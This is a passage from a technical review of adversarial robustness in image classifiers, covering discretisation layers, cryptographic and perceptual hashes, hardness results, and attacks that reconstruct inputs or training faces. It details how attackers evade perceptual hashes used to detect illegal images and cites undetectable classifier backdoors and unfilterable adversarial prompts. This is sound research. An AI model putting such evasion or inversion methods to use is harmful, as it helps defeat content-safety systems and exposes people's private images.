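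A layer that discards information can make a classifier less robust without reducing its clean accuracy. Suppose a one-pixel image of a cat has the value 0.58, one of a dog has the value 0.64, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.02. A layer that rounds down to one decimal place turns these into 0.5 and 0.6, so a classifier can still tell them apart. But if the attacker raises the cat to 0.60, the classifier receives 0.6 for both images and must get one of them wrong. Without the layer, a classifier with its threshold at 0.61 would get both right under any attack of this size.

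Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, measure a layer by the smallest budget at which two images collide:

$$\epsilon_g(u,v)=\min_{g(u')=g(v')}\;\max\big(\|u'-u\|,\,\|v'-v\|\big)$$

Without a layer, two images collide at a budget of half the distance between them, since the attacker can move both to the midpoint. The cat and the dog collide at 0.03 without rounding and 0.02 with it. Averaging two pixels can reduce the budget much more. The images (0.2, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.4) are 0.36 apart in the l2 norm, so without averaging they collide at a budget of 0.18. Their averages are 0.40 and 0.45, and the attacker can bring both to 0.425 by changing each pixel by 0.025, an l2 change of 0.035.

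### Why rounding works on MNIST

Pixel discretisation replaces each pixel value with the nearest entry in a short list, or codebook. In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) asked whether a codebook fitted to the data would withstand white-box attacks better than simple rounding. They began with rounding to k evenly spaced levels:

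$$T(x)=\frac{\lfloor (k-1)\,x+0.5\rfloor}{k-1}$$

With k = 2, every pixel becomes black or white. The attack was BPDA, with a smooth weighted average of the levels as the stand-in. The networks below had ordinary training, and the group retrained them on rounded images where the layer was present:

| Dataset and budget | Levels | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 256 (no rounding) | 99.2% | 0.0% |
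| MNIST, 0.3 | 2 | 99.1% | 80.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 256 (no rounding) | 91.2% | 0.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 2 | 86.4% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 256 (no rounding) | 95.0% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 16 | 94.2% | 13.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 8 | 92.3% | 28.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2 | 80.4% | 46.4% |

On MNIST, the input layer makes the classifier much more robust with almost no loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, each gain in robustness lowers clean accuracy, and the perturbation budget is only a quarter of the usual one. With adversarially trained networks, rounding the input to two levels raised MNIST accuracy under attack from 92.7% to 97.3%. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, rounding to between 8 and 32 levels raised accuracy under attack only from 45.5% to about 47%.

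Codebooks fitted to the training images did little better. One algorithm picks the most common colour in those images, removes all pixels close to it, and repeats. With 300 colours chosen this way, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 7.6% accuracy under attack, or 20.5% after retraining.

Chen and colleagues explain the difference by how well the pixel values separate. Their theorem assumes that every pixel is a slightly noisy copy of one of a few true colours, which lie at least Γ apart. The noise is at most Γ/8, and the codebook estimates each true colour with an error of at most ν, where ν is less than Γ/16. An attacker with a budget of 5ν can then never push a pixel to the wrong entry, because the noise, the attack and the codebook's error add up to less than half the gap:

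$$\frac{\Gamma}{8}+5\nu+\nu \;<\; \frac{2\Gamma}{16}+\frac{5\Gamma}{16}+\frac{\Gamma}{16}=\frac{\Gamma}{2}$$

The classifier only has to tolerate the codebook's error, ν, instead of an attack five times as large. For black and white pixels Γ is 1, so the theorem covers attacks of up to about 0.31, just above the usual 0.3 for MNIST. Real digits do not quite fit this assumption because the edges of their strokes are grey. An attack of 0.3 leaves a pixel at 0.9 white, but it lowers one at 0.6 to 0.3, which turns it black.

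The group also computed a certificate for individual images. For each pixel, they listed the codebook entries that an attacker could reach within the budget, then ran the classifier on every combination. If it classifies every combination correctly, no attack within the budget can succeed. With an adversarially trained network, this method certified 96.4% of the 10,000 MNIST test images at a budget of 0.1. This is direct evidence that discarding information can help a trained network, since missing gradients cannot affect an exhaustive check. It does not show that the layer is necessary. Zhang and Liang, whose defence is discussed next, cite a training method that certifies 97.7% at the same budget.

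At a budget of 0.3, the certificate covers only 4.3% of images. Nearly all the others had too many combinations to check, so they may or may not be vulnerable. In the median MNIST image, 47 of the 784 pixels can change to the other colour, which gives 2⁴⁷ possible rounded images. The median CIFAR-10 image, with 300 colours, has about 300²⁷⁶ possible rounded images.

Chen and colleagues argue from this count that neither discretisation nor thermometer encoding is likely to protect natural images. A layer with few colours merges images that the classifier needs to distinguish, while one with many colours leaves most pixel values close to a boundary between colours. The argument is plausible but not a proof, because the count measures how many images the attacker can choose from, not how many of them fool the classifier. An adversarially trained network kept 46.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the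 same 300 colours.

### A certificate for random rounding

In *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, Zhang and Liang (2019) add Gaussian noise to every pixel, then replace each pixel with the nearest of a few colours, usually chosen from the image itself. Because the noise is random, each input image has a probability distribution over possible discretized images. If the original and perturbed images have nearly the same distribution, any classifier must give nearly the same mixture of answers for both.

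They measure the difference between the distributions P and P′ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under P of log(P/P′). The certificate holds if

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,P') < \tfrac12 m^2$$

where m is the probability of the correct class on the unperturbed image minus the highest probability of any other class. If these are 0.9 and 0.1, then m is 0.8 and the divergence must be below 0.32. A majority vote over enough runs will then almost certainly be right.

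Noise alone gives a poor certificate. With a standard deviation of 0.15 and a budget of 0.1, each MNIST pixel can contribute 0.22 to the divergence, or 174 over the whole image. Rounding the noisy pixel to black or white greatly reduces its contribution if the original value is far from the boundary. An attack raises the chance that a black pixel turns white only from about 0.04% to 0.4%, so the pixel contributes 0.0025. A grey pixel at 0.5 still contributes 0.14. The certificate therefore depends on well-separated pixel values, as ordinary discretisation does.

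Even at 0.0025 per pixel, the divergence over 784 pixels adds up to 1.9, and a valid certificate allows at most 0.5. Zhang and Liang first shrank the digits, to about 7 by 7 pixels at this budget. They then certified a larger share of images than the undefended network classified correctly under attack, which was only 12.0%. However, when the colours come from the image, the bound has an extra term of 22 at the paper's stated settings. The certificates at this budget are therefore valid only if the two colours were the same for every image, an option that the paper describes without stating whether it applies here.

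On ImageNet, the certificate covers only budgets below 0.1/255, a tenth of the smallest change that an 8-bit image can record. Under a ten-step attack at 4/255 that averaged 100 gradients per step, accuracy was 29.4% with random rounding, 11.4% with noise alone and 2.3% for the undefended network. At 1/255, random rounding did no better than noise alone. The certificate guarantees no accuracy at either budget, so a stronger attack could lower these figures.

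*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) had already attacked a similar layer, which adds noise before reducing the bit depth, on 100 ImageNet images. Combining BPDA and EOT defeated the layer, but required l2 changes above 0.025 or 0.035, depending on the setting. Layers without randomness were defeated with changes below 0.02.

### Finding the layer that loses the information

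More recently, Bhagoji and colleagues used collisions to find where a network loses robustness. They treat the first few layers as g and ask how well any classifier could do on the output of those layers. They draw a graph in which each image is a point and a line joins any two images that collide and have different labels. If one cat collides with two dogs, the best classifier gets both dogs right and the cat wrong. For two classes, the graph determines the best possible result exactly.

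Finding all the collisions is hard for a network with ReLUs, because each ReLU maps every negative value to zero. For example, suppose a layer of two ReLUs receives the inputs (1, 4) and (9, −5). An attacker who can move each input by an l2 distance of 5 can change them to (4, 0) and (4, −5), which the layer maps to the same output, (4, 0). Without the layer, the attacker would need a budget of 6.02 to make them collide. Bhagoji and colleagues search for such pairs by solving a series of convex problems. The search may miss some collisions, but each one it finds is real, so their estimate of the unavoidable loss is never too high.

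The method was applied to pairs of classes from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In a fully connected network, the first linear layer, which reduces 784 values to 300, raised the unavoidable loss, and the ReLUs that followed raised the loss considerably further. Narrower networks did worse. Linear convolutional layers did not raise the loss, because they output more values than they receive. Adversarial training made the layers more robust, though training with a larger budget did not always help.

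Wang and Cullina (2026) point out a limitation of the method in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer*. It counts every layer without collisions as perfectly robust, because later layers could in principle undo whatever that layer did. A scrambled brightness table would get a perfect score. The method therefore attributes vulnerability only to layers that reduce dimension, and it provides no information about most layers of a convolutional network, whose outputs are much larger than the image.

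Wang and Cullina address this by adding a random linear projection to fewer dimensions after the layer they want to measure, and looking for collisions in the projected output. Two images should then collide easily if small perturbations move the layer's output about as far as a change of class does. This tests both whether the layer keeps the information and how well it arranges it.

Some experimental evidence also suggests that reducing dimension makes classifiers less robust. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers* (2025) reports better clean accuracy and robustness after enlarging the input or shrinking the network's internal representations less. But these changes affect the whole network, so they do not isolate the effect of lost information.

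### When a classifier ignores too much

An ordinary adversarial example changes the classifier's answer but not what the image shows. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) defines the opposite failure, an invariance-based adversarial example, as an input whose true class has changed while the classifier's output has not. A layer that erases every perturbation would do well on ordinary adversarial examples but badly on invariance-based ones.

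To show how much information classifiers ignore, researchers built an invertible network, which turns an image into an equally long list of numbers. For ImageNet, the first 1,000 numbers are the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. The network's error rate was 29.5%, close to that of a standard ResNet-18. They combined the scores from one image with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first. They found the same weakness in an ordinary ResNet-152, using a gradient search to match the scores approximately.

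Jacobsen and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all of it. They proposed adding a training term that removes class information from the ignored numbers, which pushes that information into the scores. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) found that networks trained against small perturbations were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended networks.

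Chaturvedi and Garain (2019), in *Mimic and Fool*, used the same weakness to attack systems that caption photographs or answer questions about them. Such systems often pass the image through a standard network, f, and work only from the features it produces. The attack starts from a blank image and searches for an image I whose d features match those of a real photograph:

$$\min_I\; \frac{\|f(I)-f(I_{\text{photo}})\|_2^2}{d}$$

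The resulting images look like noise, but two captioning systems gave them exactly the same caption as the original photograph in 74.0% and 81.0% of cases, and a question-answering system gave the same answer in 87.1%. When the search started from a fixed photograph and changed it only slightly, the success rates were between 50% and 73%. The attacker needs only the system's feature network.

An invertible feature network can still be fooled, even though no two images have identical features. Chaturvedi and Garain showed this on i-RevNet, which maps images to features one-to-one. They altered a photograph of one class to match the features of each of 100 photographs from other classes. With a perturbation budget of 2/255, the network gave the altered photograph the target's class in 86% of cases, and with 10/255 in all of them. Similar features were enough for the classifier to confuse the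 images. Keeping all the information does not change the best achievable robustness, but training does not necessarily produce a classifier that uses that information well.

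## Could a cryptographic hash make adversarial examples infeasible to find?

The ceiling on robustness for a fixed layer assumes an attacker who can try every perturbation within the budget. No real attacker can do this, because at a budget of 8/255 each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, which gives about 10³⁷⁸⁰ candidates. Cryptography relies on the same difference between what exists and what can be found. A valid forged signature exists for every message, but nobody can find it in a reasonable time. Wang and colleagues wanted their layers to make adversarial examples infeasible to find in the same way, but their proofs of hardness failed.

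### What an ordinary hash provides

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a digest of 256 bits. It is one-way if nobody given the digest of a random input can feasibly find any input with that digest. It is collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same digest. Collisions must exist, because a CIFAR-10 image has 24,576 bits and the digest only 256, but a generic search for one takes about 2¹²⁸ evaluations of the hash. Formally, an attacker is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with problem size, and a task is infeasible if every efficient attacker has a negligible chance of success. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, so results that use them are conditional on their existence.

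Neither resistance to inversion nor resistance to collisions makes a classifier robust. Wang and colleagues rejected MD5 and SHA-1 because these hashes destroy the similarity between images. Flipping a single input bit changes about half the bits of the digest. Suppose a defender assigned one of ten classes to every possible digest. An attacker could change one pixel by one brightness level and get an effectively random new digest, which the classifier would get wrong about nine times in ten. The attacker would not need to invert the hash or find a collision.

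If one in a million perturbations fools the classifier, an attacker guessing at random will find one in about a million tries, whatever the input layer computes. For any such defence to work, adversarial examples would have to be far rarer, say one in 2¹⁰⁰, so the classifier would have to give nearly all images close to a given image the same class as that image.

### A hash that preserves distance

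Property-preserving hashing makes it possible to compute one chosen fact about two inputs from their digests. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* (Asghar, Zhang and Kaafar, 2025) presents the first such hash for a version of the ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between pixel values. The hash was meant to let a server recognise slightly altered copies of the images in a database without storing the images themselves.

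The hash treats an image as n whole numbers xᵢ from 0 to 255. It uses a prime p larger than n and assigns each pixel a different non-zero number aᵢ below p. The digest consists of the first t + 1 coefficients, modulo p, of the polynomial

$$\sigma_x(z)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-a_i z)^{x_i}$$

where t is the distance threshold. Dividing one digest by another cancels everything that the two images share. For the images x = (5, 3, 8) and y = (6, 3, 6),

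$$\frac{\sigma_y(z)}{\sigma_x(z)}=\frac{1-a_1z}{(1-a_3z)^2}$$

The numerator's degree is the total brightening, 1, and the denominator's degree is the total darkening, 2. For close images, the extended Euclidean algorithm, a standard method for finding common divisors, recovers both degrees from the shortened polynomials. The two digests are therefore enough to determine whether both totals are below their limits, each about t/2.

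In the security definition, the attacker knows the hash, including every aᵢ, and chooses both images. Let P(x, y) be 1 if the images are close and 0 otherwise, and let E be the answer computed from the digests. The hash is robust against evasion if every efficient attacker satisfies

$$\Pr\big[E(h(x),h(y))\neq P(x,y)\;\big|\;P(x,y)=1\big]\le \mathrm{negligible}$$

For this hash the probability is exactly zero, because the algebra always gives the right answer for a close pair. The guarantee holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, so it does not depend on computational hardness.

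Computational hardness would matter for the other two attacks, but there is little evidence of it. For distant images not chosen by an attacker, simulations suggest an error rate of about 1/p³ at the recommended setting, which is below 2⁻⁵¹ for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Asghar and colleagues have no proof that an attacker who knows the hash cannot construct a collision. They also suggest that inverting a digest requires trying all 256ⁿ images, but that figure only describes a brute-force search.

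Another inversion takes much less computation and works at one of the settings Asghar and colleagues used. If two pixels have the values (3, 1) and a = (1, 2), the polynomial begins 1 − 5z + 9z². The coefficient of z gives x₁ + 2x₂ = 5, and the coefficients of z and z² together give x₁ + 4x₂ = 5² − 2 × 9 = 7, so x must be (3, 1). In general, the digest gives the sum of aᵢᵏxᵢ modulo p for every k up to t. If t is at least n and p is larger than any pixel value, these linear equations determine the whole image. Asghar and colleagues measured running times for greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with n = 784, t = 2,007 and p = 787. This setting meets both conditions, so anyone who knows the aᵢ can recover the image exactly. The digest has about 19,000 bits, three times as many as the image. With t = 78 it shrinks to 749 bits, and the equations no longer determine a unique image. The server can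 compare digests without knowing the aᵢ, but users need them to hash their images.

Comparing two of the small images takes 0.08 seconds. The researchers divide a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into 1,000 blocks, each of which takes 0.013 seconds, so comparing it with each image in the database takes about 13 seconds. At this threshold, brightening every pixel by two levels out of 255 avoids a match. Loosening the threshold enough to match a picture darkened to a quarter of its brightness raises the time to more than four minutes.

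This hash compares images but does not classify them. Among 9,459 ImageNet photographs, no two were close at any threshold up to 325,000, slightly below the one used for the timings. That is good for a matching service, but a new photograph of a dog would match none of the dogs in the database. Training a network on the digests is unlikely to help either, because changing one pixel by one level changed an average of 2,004 of the 2,007 variable coefficients, as many as replacing the image with an unrelated one.

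### Perceptual hashes under attack

Perceptual hashes give similar digests to pictures that look alike, which is closer to what a classifier needs. Online platforms use them to find copies of known illegal images. Attackers therefore have a strong motive to evade them, and researchers have tested them much as they test classifiers.

Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, attacked three widely used hashes with up to 5,000 queries per image, on 100 ImageNet photographs. An attack succeeded if it changed more than 30% of the digest's bits while keeping the normalised l2 change to the image below 0.1. They also tested a defence that flips a tenth of the bits at random:

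| Hash | Developer | Digest | Best attack | Best attack with random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | Microsoft | 1,152 bits | 92% | 27% |
| PDQ | Meta | 256 bits | 1% | 0% |
| NeuralHash | Apple | 96 bits | 28% | 2% |

Madden and colleagues conclude that the hashes are notably robust, which is hard to reconcile with the 92% for PhotoDNA. PDQ's result depends on the query limit. Madden and colleagues cite an earlier attack that used up to eight million queries and succeeded on 73% of images at about the same distortion. The random flips may also offer little protection against an attacker who repeats queries. If the flips are independent for each query, a majority vote over five answers recovers each bit with probability above 99%.

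Making an image match a chosen digest was much harder. None of the attacks brought the digest to within 10% of the target.

To test inversion, Madden and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct images from their digests. It had some success with PhotoDNA digests of handwritten digits and faces, although the people could not be identified from the results. It failed on STL-10, a more varied set of object photographs, even when the images were black and white. One network's failure is weak evidence that a hash is one-way. The cryptographic definition is also stricter, because any image with the right digest counts as a successful inversion, even if it doesn't resemble the original.

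*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) strengthened eight neural perceptual hashes without retraining them. Its system, DualShield, changes each reference image by up to 16/255 before publication, to move it away from the boundary between match and non-match. When someone uploads an image, the system adds random noise to both the upload and the reference, compares them many times and takes a majority vote. Averaged over three l2 budgets, white-box evasion fell from 98.6% to 11.8% and black-box evasion from 20.6% to 1.3%. With DualShield, the white-box rate rose from 0.09% at a budget of 40 to 4.6% at 90 and 30.8% at 180.

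The white-box figures may be too low. Sun and colleagues describe an attack with 300 PGD steps and three random starts, but they do not mention using EOT to average gradients over the matching noise. The average also includes a hash that matched every pair of unrelated images in the test. Without that hash, white-box evasion is 13.5%. Robustness to ordinary editing fell in some cases. For one hash, the share of cropped, rotated or otherwise edited copies that escaped detection rose from 0.5% to 23.6%. The first half of the defence also requires control over publication, which a platform does not have for illegal images already in circulation.

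DualShield also comes with a certificate. If the noise has standard deviation s, and a match occurs with a probability of at least q, then no change to the uploaded image shorter than

$$R=s\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$$

can reverse the majority vote, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Sun and colleagues used s = 0.1 and 5,000 comparisons. Even if all 5,000 are matches, they can establish only that q is at least 0.9986, at the chosen confidence level, so R cannot exceed 0.2993. Seven of the eight hashes reached that limit on average. Doubling the radius would take about seven billion comparisons. If a change of length 0.3 is spread evenly over a 512-by-512 colour image, it alters each value by less than a tenth of a brightness level, and the smallest budget in the attacks was 133 times as large. This guarantee, too, holds against attackers with unlimited computing power. Between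 0.3 and 40, the defence rests on attacks having failed.

### A problem where hardness protects the classifier

Computational hardness can provably protect a classifier, at least for specially constructed data. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) defines robustness as a game in which a challenger trains a classifier and draws a test input. An efficient attacker may then change a limited number of the input's bits, and wins if the classifier mislabels the result without flagging it as tampered with.

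Their construction starts from any classifier f that has adversarial examples, and uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a private key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures, and nobody without the private key can feasibly sign a new message. The construction then changes the data and the classifier:

1. For every input x, the process that generates the data creates a fresh pair of keys and signs x.
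2. It attaches the signature and the public key to x. An error-correcting code protects the public key, so a decoder can recover it even if an attacker has changed many of its bits.
3. The classifier checks the signature. It outputs f(x) if the signature is valid and rejects the input otherwise.

An attacker who changes x needs a valid signature for the new version. Forging one under the original key is infeasible, and substituting another key would take more changes than the budget allows. Publishing the classifier's code does not help the attacker, because the classifier contains no secret. An attacker with unlimited time, however, can try every possible signature. Because the signature is short, the forged version stays within a small budget, and all of f's adversarial examples work again.

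The proof needs signatures much shorter than the input, which Garg and colleagues obtain by assuming that some one-way functions take exponential time to invert. In a second construction, the classifier cannot reject inputs. The label records whether the input carries a valid signature, and the data contains many copies of that signature so that an attacker cannot spoil them all. Computationally efficient attackers almost never succeed, while attackers with unlimited computing power can make the classifier wrong half the time.

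Photographs do not come with signatures. If cameras signed them, the check would stop an attacker who edits the file, but someone who puts a sticker on a road sign would get a correctly signed picture of the altered sign. Ordinary resizing would also invalidate the signature. The proof limits how many bits the attacker can change, whereas an l-infinity attacker may change every pixel slightly and could replace an entire key and signature hidden in the lowest bits of the pixels.

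For some problems, computational hardness cannot prevent an attack. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier proof by two of them for inputs whose coordinates are statistically independent. If the attacker is limited by how many coordinates can be changed, an efficient attacker can find adversarial examples by changing only a small fraction of them. The proof does not settle the matter for images, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly dependent.

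### Problems where hardness obstructs the defender

Computational hardness can also prevent a defender from finding a robust classifier that exists. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) constructs a task that a simple linear classifier can learn and for which a robust classifier exists. A modest number of examples is enough in principle to identify the robust classifier, but any learner that uses only approximate averages over the data needs exponentially many steps to find it. Most common training methods, including gradient descent, work this way. The result relies on no unproved assumption, but it does not rule out that another kind of learner could find the robust classifier efficiently.

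*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended this to all efficient learners. In a simplified version of its task, one class consists of random bits and the other of bits from a generator that imitates randomness. An extra bit at the front reveals the class, so an accurate classifier is easy to learn, but an attacker can overwrite that bit. The classifier then has to distinguish the generator's output from true randomness, which is feasible given the two prime factors of a certain large number. Learning to do so without the factors is infeasible under the quadratic residuosity assumption, a standard cryptographic assumption about the difficulty of recognising squares in modular arithmetic.

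Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, noticed that the efficient classifier for this task tolerates only a small, fixed number of changed bits. Assuming only that one-way functions exist, they used error-correcting codes to build a task whose robust classifier tolerates changes to an eighth of the bits. In another of their tasks, a robust classifier exists, but no robust classifier can run efficiently.

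Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse, that any task with an efficient robust classifier that is infeasible to learn, in their strong sense, would yield a one-way function. They would be very surprised if classifying photographs did so, and they suggest that natural tasks have a learnable robust classifier but researchers have not yet found the right algorithm. Garg and colleagues have a similar converse for attackers. If the data is easy to generate, a substantial gap in success between efficient and computationally unlimited attackers yields puzzles that are hard on average. By the same reasoning, such a gap is unlikely to appear in an image classifier by accident, so a designer would have to build it in.

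Recent work has mostly approached the question from the learner's or the attacker's side. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) observes that a learning algorithm can match the accuracy of the best robust classifier without producing a robust one, and asks whether every robust function has a robust approximation that is easy to compute. It also recounts an earlier result in which cryptography protects the attacker, by hiding a backdoor in a classifier so well that its user cannot detect it. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) cites a result about language models in which computational hardness again protects the attacker, because no efficient filter can distinguish adversarial prompts from harmless ones.

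### What an image classifier would need

A property-preserving hash for classification would have to preserve whether two pictures show the same kind of object. Unlike distance, this property has no formula. The only usable definition of "shows a dog" is a trained classifier, and a hash that preserved the classifier's outputs would also preserve its mistakes. The designer would need either a classifier that was already robust, which would make the hash unnecessary, or a way to make the mistakes infeasible to find without removing them.

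The second option requires a system that reveals nothing that would help an attacker find its mistakes. Perceptual hashes don't meet this requirement because small changes to a picture change the digest gradually, so an attacker can make progress step by step. Hiding the digest and the scores would not be enough, since label-only attacks use just the predicted class. The system would have to resist those attacks too and still recognise new photographs.

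The defence would also need a proof that anyone who can find adversarial examples efficiently can also solve a problem that cryptographers already believe is hard for typical instances. The proof would have to cover natural photographs, whose distribution nobody can write down. Garg and colleagues avoided that difficulty by using a secure signature scheme, which protects messages from any distribution, but they had to change the data to use it. They left open whether natural image classifiers could be made robust in this way, and nobody appears to have built one since.

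## Do these layers stop inputs and training data from being reconstructed?

Researchers use "inversion" for three attacks. LLE-DNN's designers wanted to block the first, in which an attacker who already has the original image converts an altered representation back into an image. Feature inversion recovers a user's private input from a layer's output. Model inversion recovers training data, such as a person's face, from a trained network.

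Non-invertibility matters more for privacy than for adversarial examples, because an attacker trying to reconstruct an image doesn't already have it. A layer that averages two pixels does nothing to stop PGD, but it hides which pixel was brighter. How well it hides this depends on what the attacker knows about typical images.

### Recovering an input from its features

Feature inversion is a risk in collaborative inference, where a phone or camera runs the first layers of a network, g, and sends their output to a server that runs the rest. A dishonest server receives o = g(x) and wants x. If it also has a copy of g, it can search for an image with matching features:

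$$\hat x = \arg\min_{x'}\; \|g(x')-o\|^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(x')$$

Ω penalises unnatural images, such as those with abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The attacker solves this optimisation problem by taking gradient steps on the pixels, which requires a useful gradient through g.

A trained decoder does not need that gradient:

1. Collect images similar to the user's.
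2. Run g on each image xⱼ and store the output with the image.
3. Train a network D to turn the outputs back into images, by minimising the sum of ‖D(g(xⱼ)) − xⱼ‖².
4. Apply D to the features that the user sends.

This attack only runs g forwards. Madden and colleagues used a decoder of this kind on perceptual hashes.

The two attacks can give opposite verdicts on the same layer. Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026), in *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference*, split an image classifier partway through and kept only the largest 5% of the features for each image. In one test, the server received just a mask of ones and zeros marking where those features were. If the features are (0.1, 3.1, 0, 2.4) and the system keeps two, the mask is (0, 1, 0, 1). The scores below measure structural similarity (SSIM) to the original photograph, which is 1 for a perfect copy:

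| What the server receives | Optimisation | Trained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.436 | 0.559 |
| Largest 5%, with values and positions | 0.213 | 0.435 |
| Positions only | 0.059 | 0.428 |
| Values only, at random positions | 0.038 | 0.145 |
| Random positions, no values | 0.036 | 0.142 |

The decoder recovered nearly as much from the mask alone as from the positions and values together, while optimisation recovered little more from the mask than from random positions. Even a decoder trained on only 100 images did better than optimisation. Turning the features into ones and zeros removed the gradient but left most of the information, so the weak optimisation result is a privacy version of gradient masking.

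The mask takes about 0.29 bits per feature, compared with 16 for the full features, so it contains 56 times less data. Yet the decoder's score fell by less than a quarter when it received the mask instead of the full features. When the decoder reconstructed photographs of faces from masks, the people in them could be identified far more often than by chance.

### Where to split the network

A device could instead run more layers before sending anything. Liu and Zhu (2025), in *Golden Partition Zone*, trained decoders to reconstruct inputs from the outputs of three networks at different depths, and found that depth alone gives no protection. They treat a mean squared error below 0.02 as a faithful reconstruction. On CIFAR-10, the error for IR-152, a deep residual network, stayed below that level up to block 48 and rose sharply at block 49. For VGG19, which has no skip connections, it rose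 from 0.066 at block 30 to 0.137 at block 39. A small six-block vision transformer gave no effective protection at any depth.

The number of features cannot fully explain this, because VGG19 outputs 32,768 numbers at both of those blocks. Liu and Zhu's explanation is that early features describe a particular image, while later ones mostly describe its class. Once the features of all dogs form a tight cluster, little remains to distinguish one dog from another. They express this as a lower bound on H(x|z), the uncertainty about the image x that remains after seeing its features z:

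$$H(x|z)\;\ge\; H(x)-\frac{D}{2}\ln\!\left(2\pi e\,\frac{R^2}{D}\right)-\ln K$$

D is the number of features, K the number of classes, and R² the mean squared distance of a class's features from their centre. A smaller R² raises the lower bound. But a higher lower bound at one depth than at another does not prove that the first leaks less, so the measured errors are better evidence.

A stronger attack could still reduce those errors. At block 50 of IR-152, the decoder's error was 0.021 on the attacker's own images and 0.057 on new ones. The decoder had overfitted, so more data might help the attacker. An improved decoder reduced the error on new images to 0.049.

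For some networks, the protection also requires the device to hold most of the parameters. A safe split leaves more than 78% of the residual network's parameters on the device, compared with 2.5% for VGG19. With faces, the reconstructions from late layers converged on a typical frontal view of each person, which hides the original photograph but may still reveal who is in it.

### Recovering training data

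The simplest form of model inversion starts from a plain grey image and changes the pixels to raise the network's score for one class, s_c:

$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(x^t + \eta\,\nabla_x s_c(x^t)\big)$$

where η is the step size. This is nearly the same as PGD, but without a perturbation budget, and it tends to find something like an adversarial example instead of a training image. Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019), in *Robust or Private?*, ran it on a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training. The network classified the image as a bird within three steps, although the finished images had little recognisable content.

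Newer attacks use a generator G, which turns a list of numbers z into a realistic face. The Plug-and-Play attack (PPA) uses one trained on photographs of other people:

1. Draw many random lists z and select promising starting points for the person the attacker wants to reconstruct.
2. Adjust each z by gradient descent, so that the target network f recognises G(z) as that person with more confidence.
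3. Keep the best of the resulting faces.

The second step minimises ℓ(f(G(z)), c) over z, where c is the person's class. The attacker needs gradients through f, including any hardening layer in it. The generator G supplies what faces have in common, so the attacker only has to extract from the network what distinguishes this person.

### Sparse coding

Sparse coding describes an image as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Dibbo, Breuer and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Sparse Coding Architectures*, used it to discard private detail. If Ω now stands for the dictionary and r for the amount of each pattern, the layer solves

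$$\min_r\; \tfrac12\|x-\Omega r\|_2^2+\lambda\|r\|_1$$

The first term keeps the description accurate, and the second penalises every pattern in use. Suppose the patterns don't overlap, an image contains them in amounts of 2.0, 0.9 and 0.3, and λ is 0.5. The solution subtracts 0.5 from each amount and replaces any negative result with zero, which gives 1.5, 0.4 and 0. The third amount can't be recovered from the output, because 0.1 would also have become 0. In a real dictionary the patterns do overlap, so the layer runs 500 iterations in which each active pattern suppresses similar ones.

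The full design, SCA, has one sparse layer on the image and another after the next ordinary layer, followed by several linear layers. Dibbo and colleagues tested it with PPA and with decoders that received the raw output of either the last hidden layer or the first linear layer. The decoders trained on held-out images from the same dataset. With λ = 0.5, the results were:

| Data and attack | SSIM, undefended | SSIM, SCA | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, SCA |
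|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, PPA | 0.718 | 0.440 | 77.9% | 72.3% |
| Faces, last hidden layer | 0.262 | 0.001 | 77.3% | 74.1% |
| Faces, first linear layer | 0.302 | 0.003 | 76.6% | 73.9% |
| Medical images, PPA | 0.396 | 0.055 | 99.8% | 88.1% |
| Medical images, last hidden layer | 0.935 | 0.003 | 99.8% | 88.1% |
| Medical images, first linear layer | 0.776 | 0.001 | 99.3% | 90.9% |

The decoders fail almost completely, which is better evidence than a failed gradient attack would be. The comparison with rival defences is less clear. The largest advantage the paper reports, a factor of 720, comes from dividing an SSIM of 0.720 by one of 0.001, so it depends heavily on rounding. On faces with the last hidden layer exposed, an older defence also reached an SSIM of 0.001. On medical images, SCA loses about 12 points of accuracy in two of the three settings.

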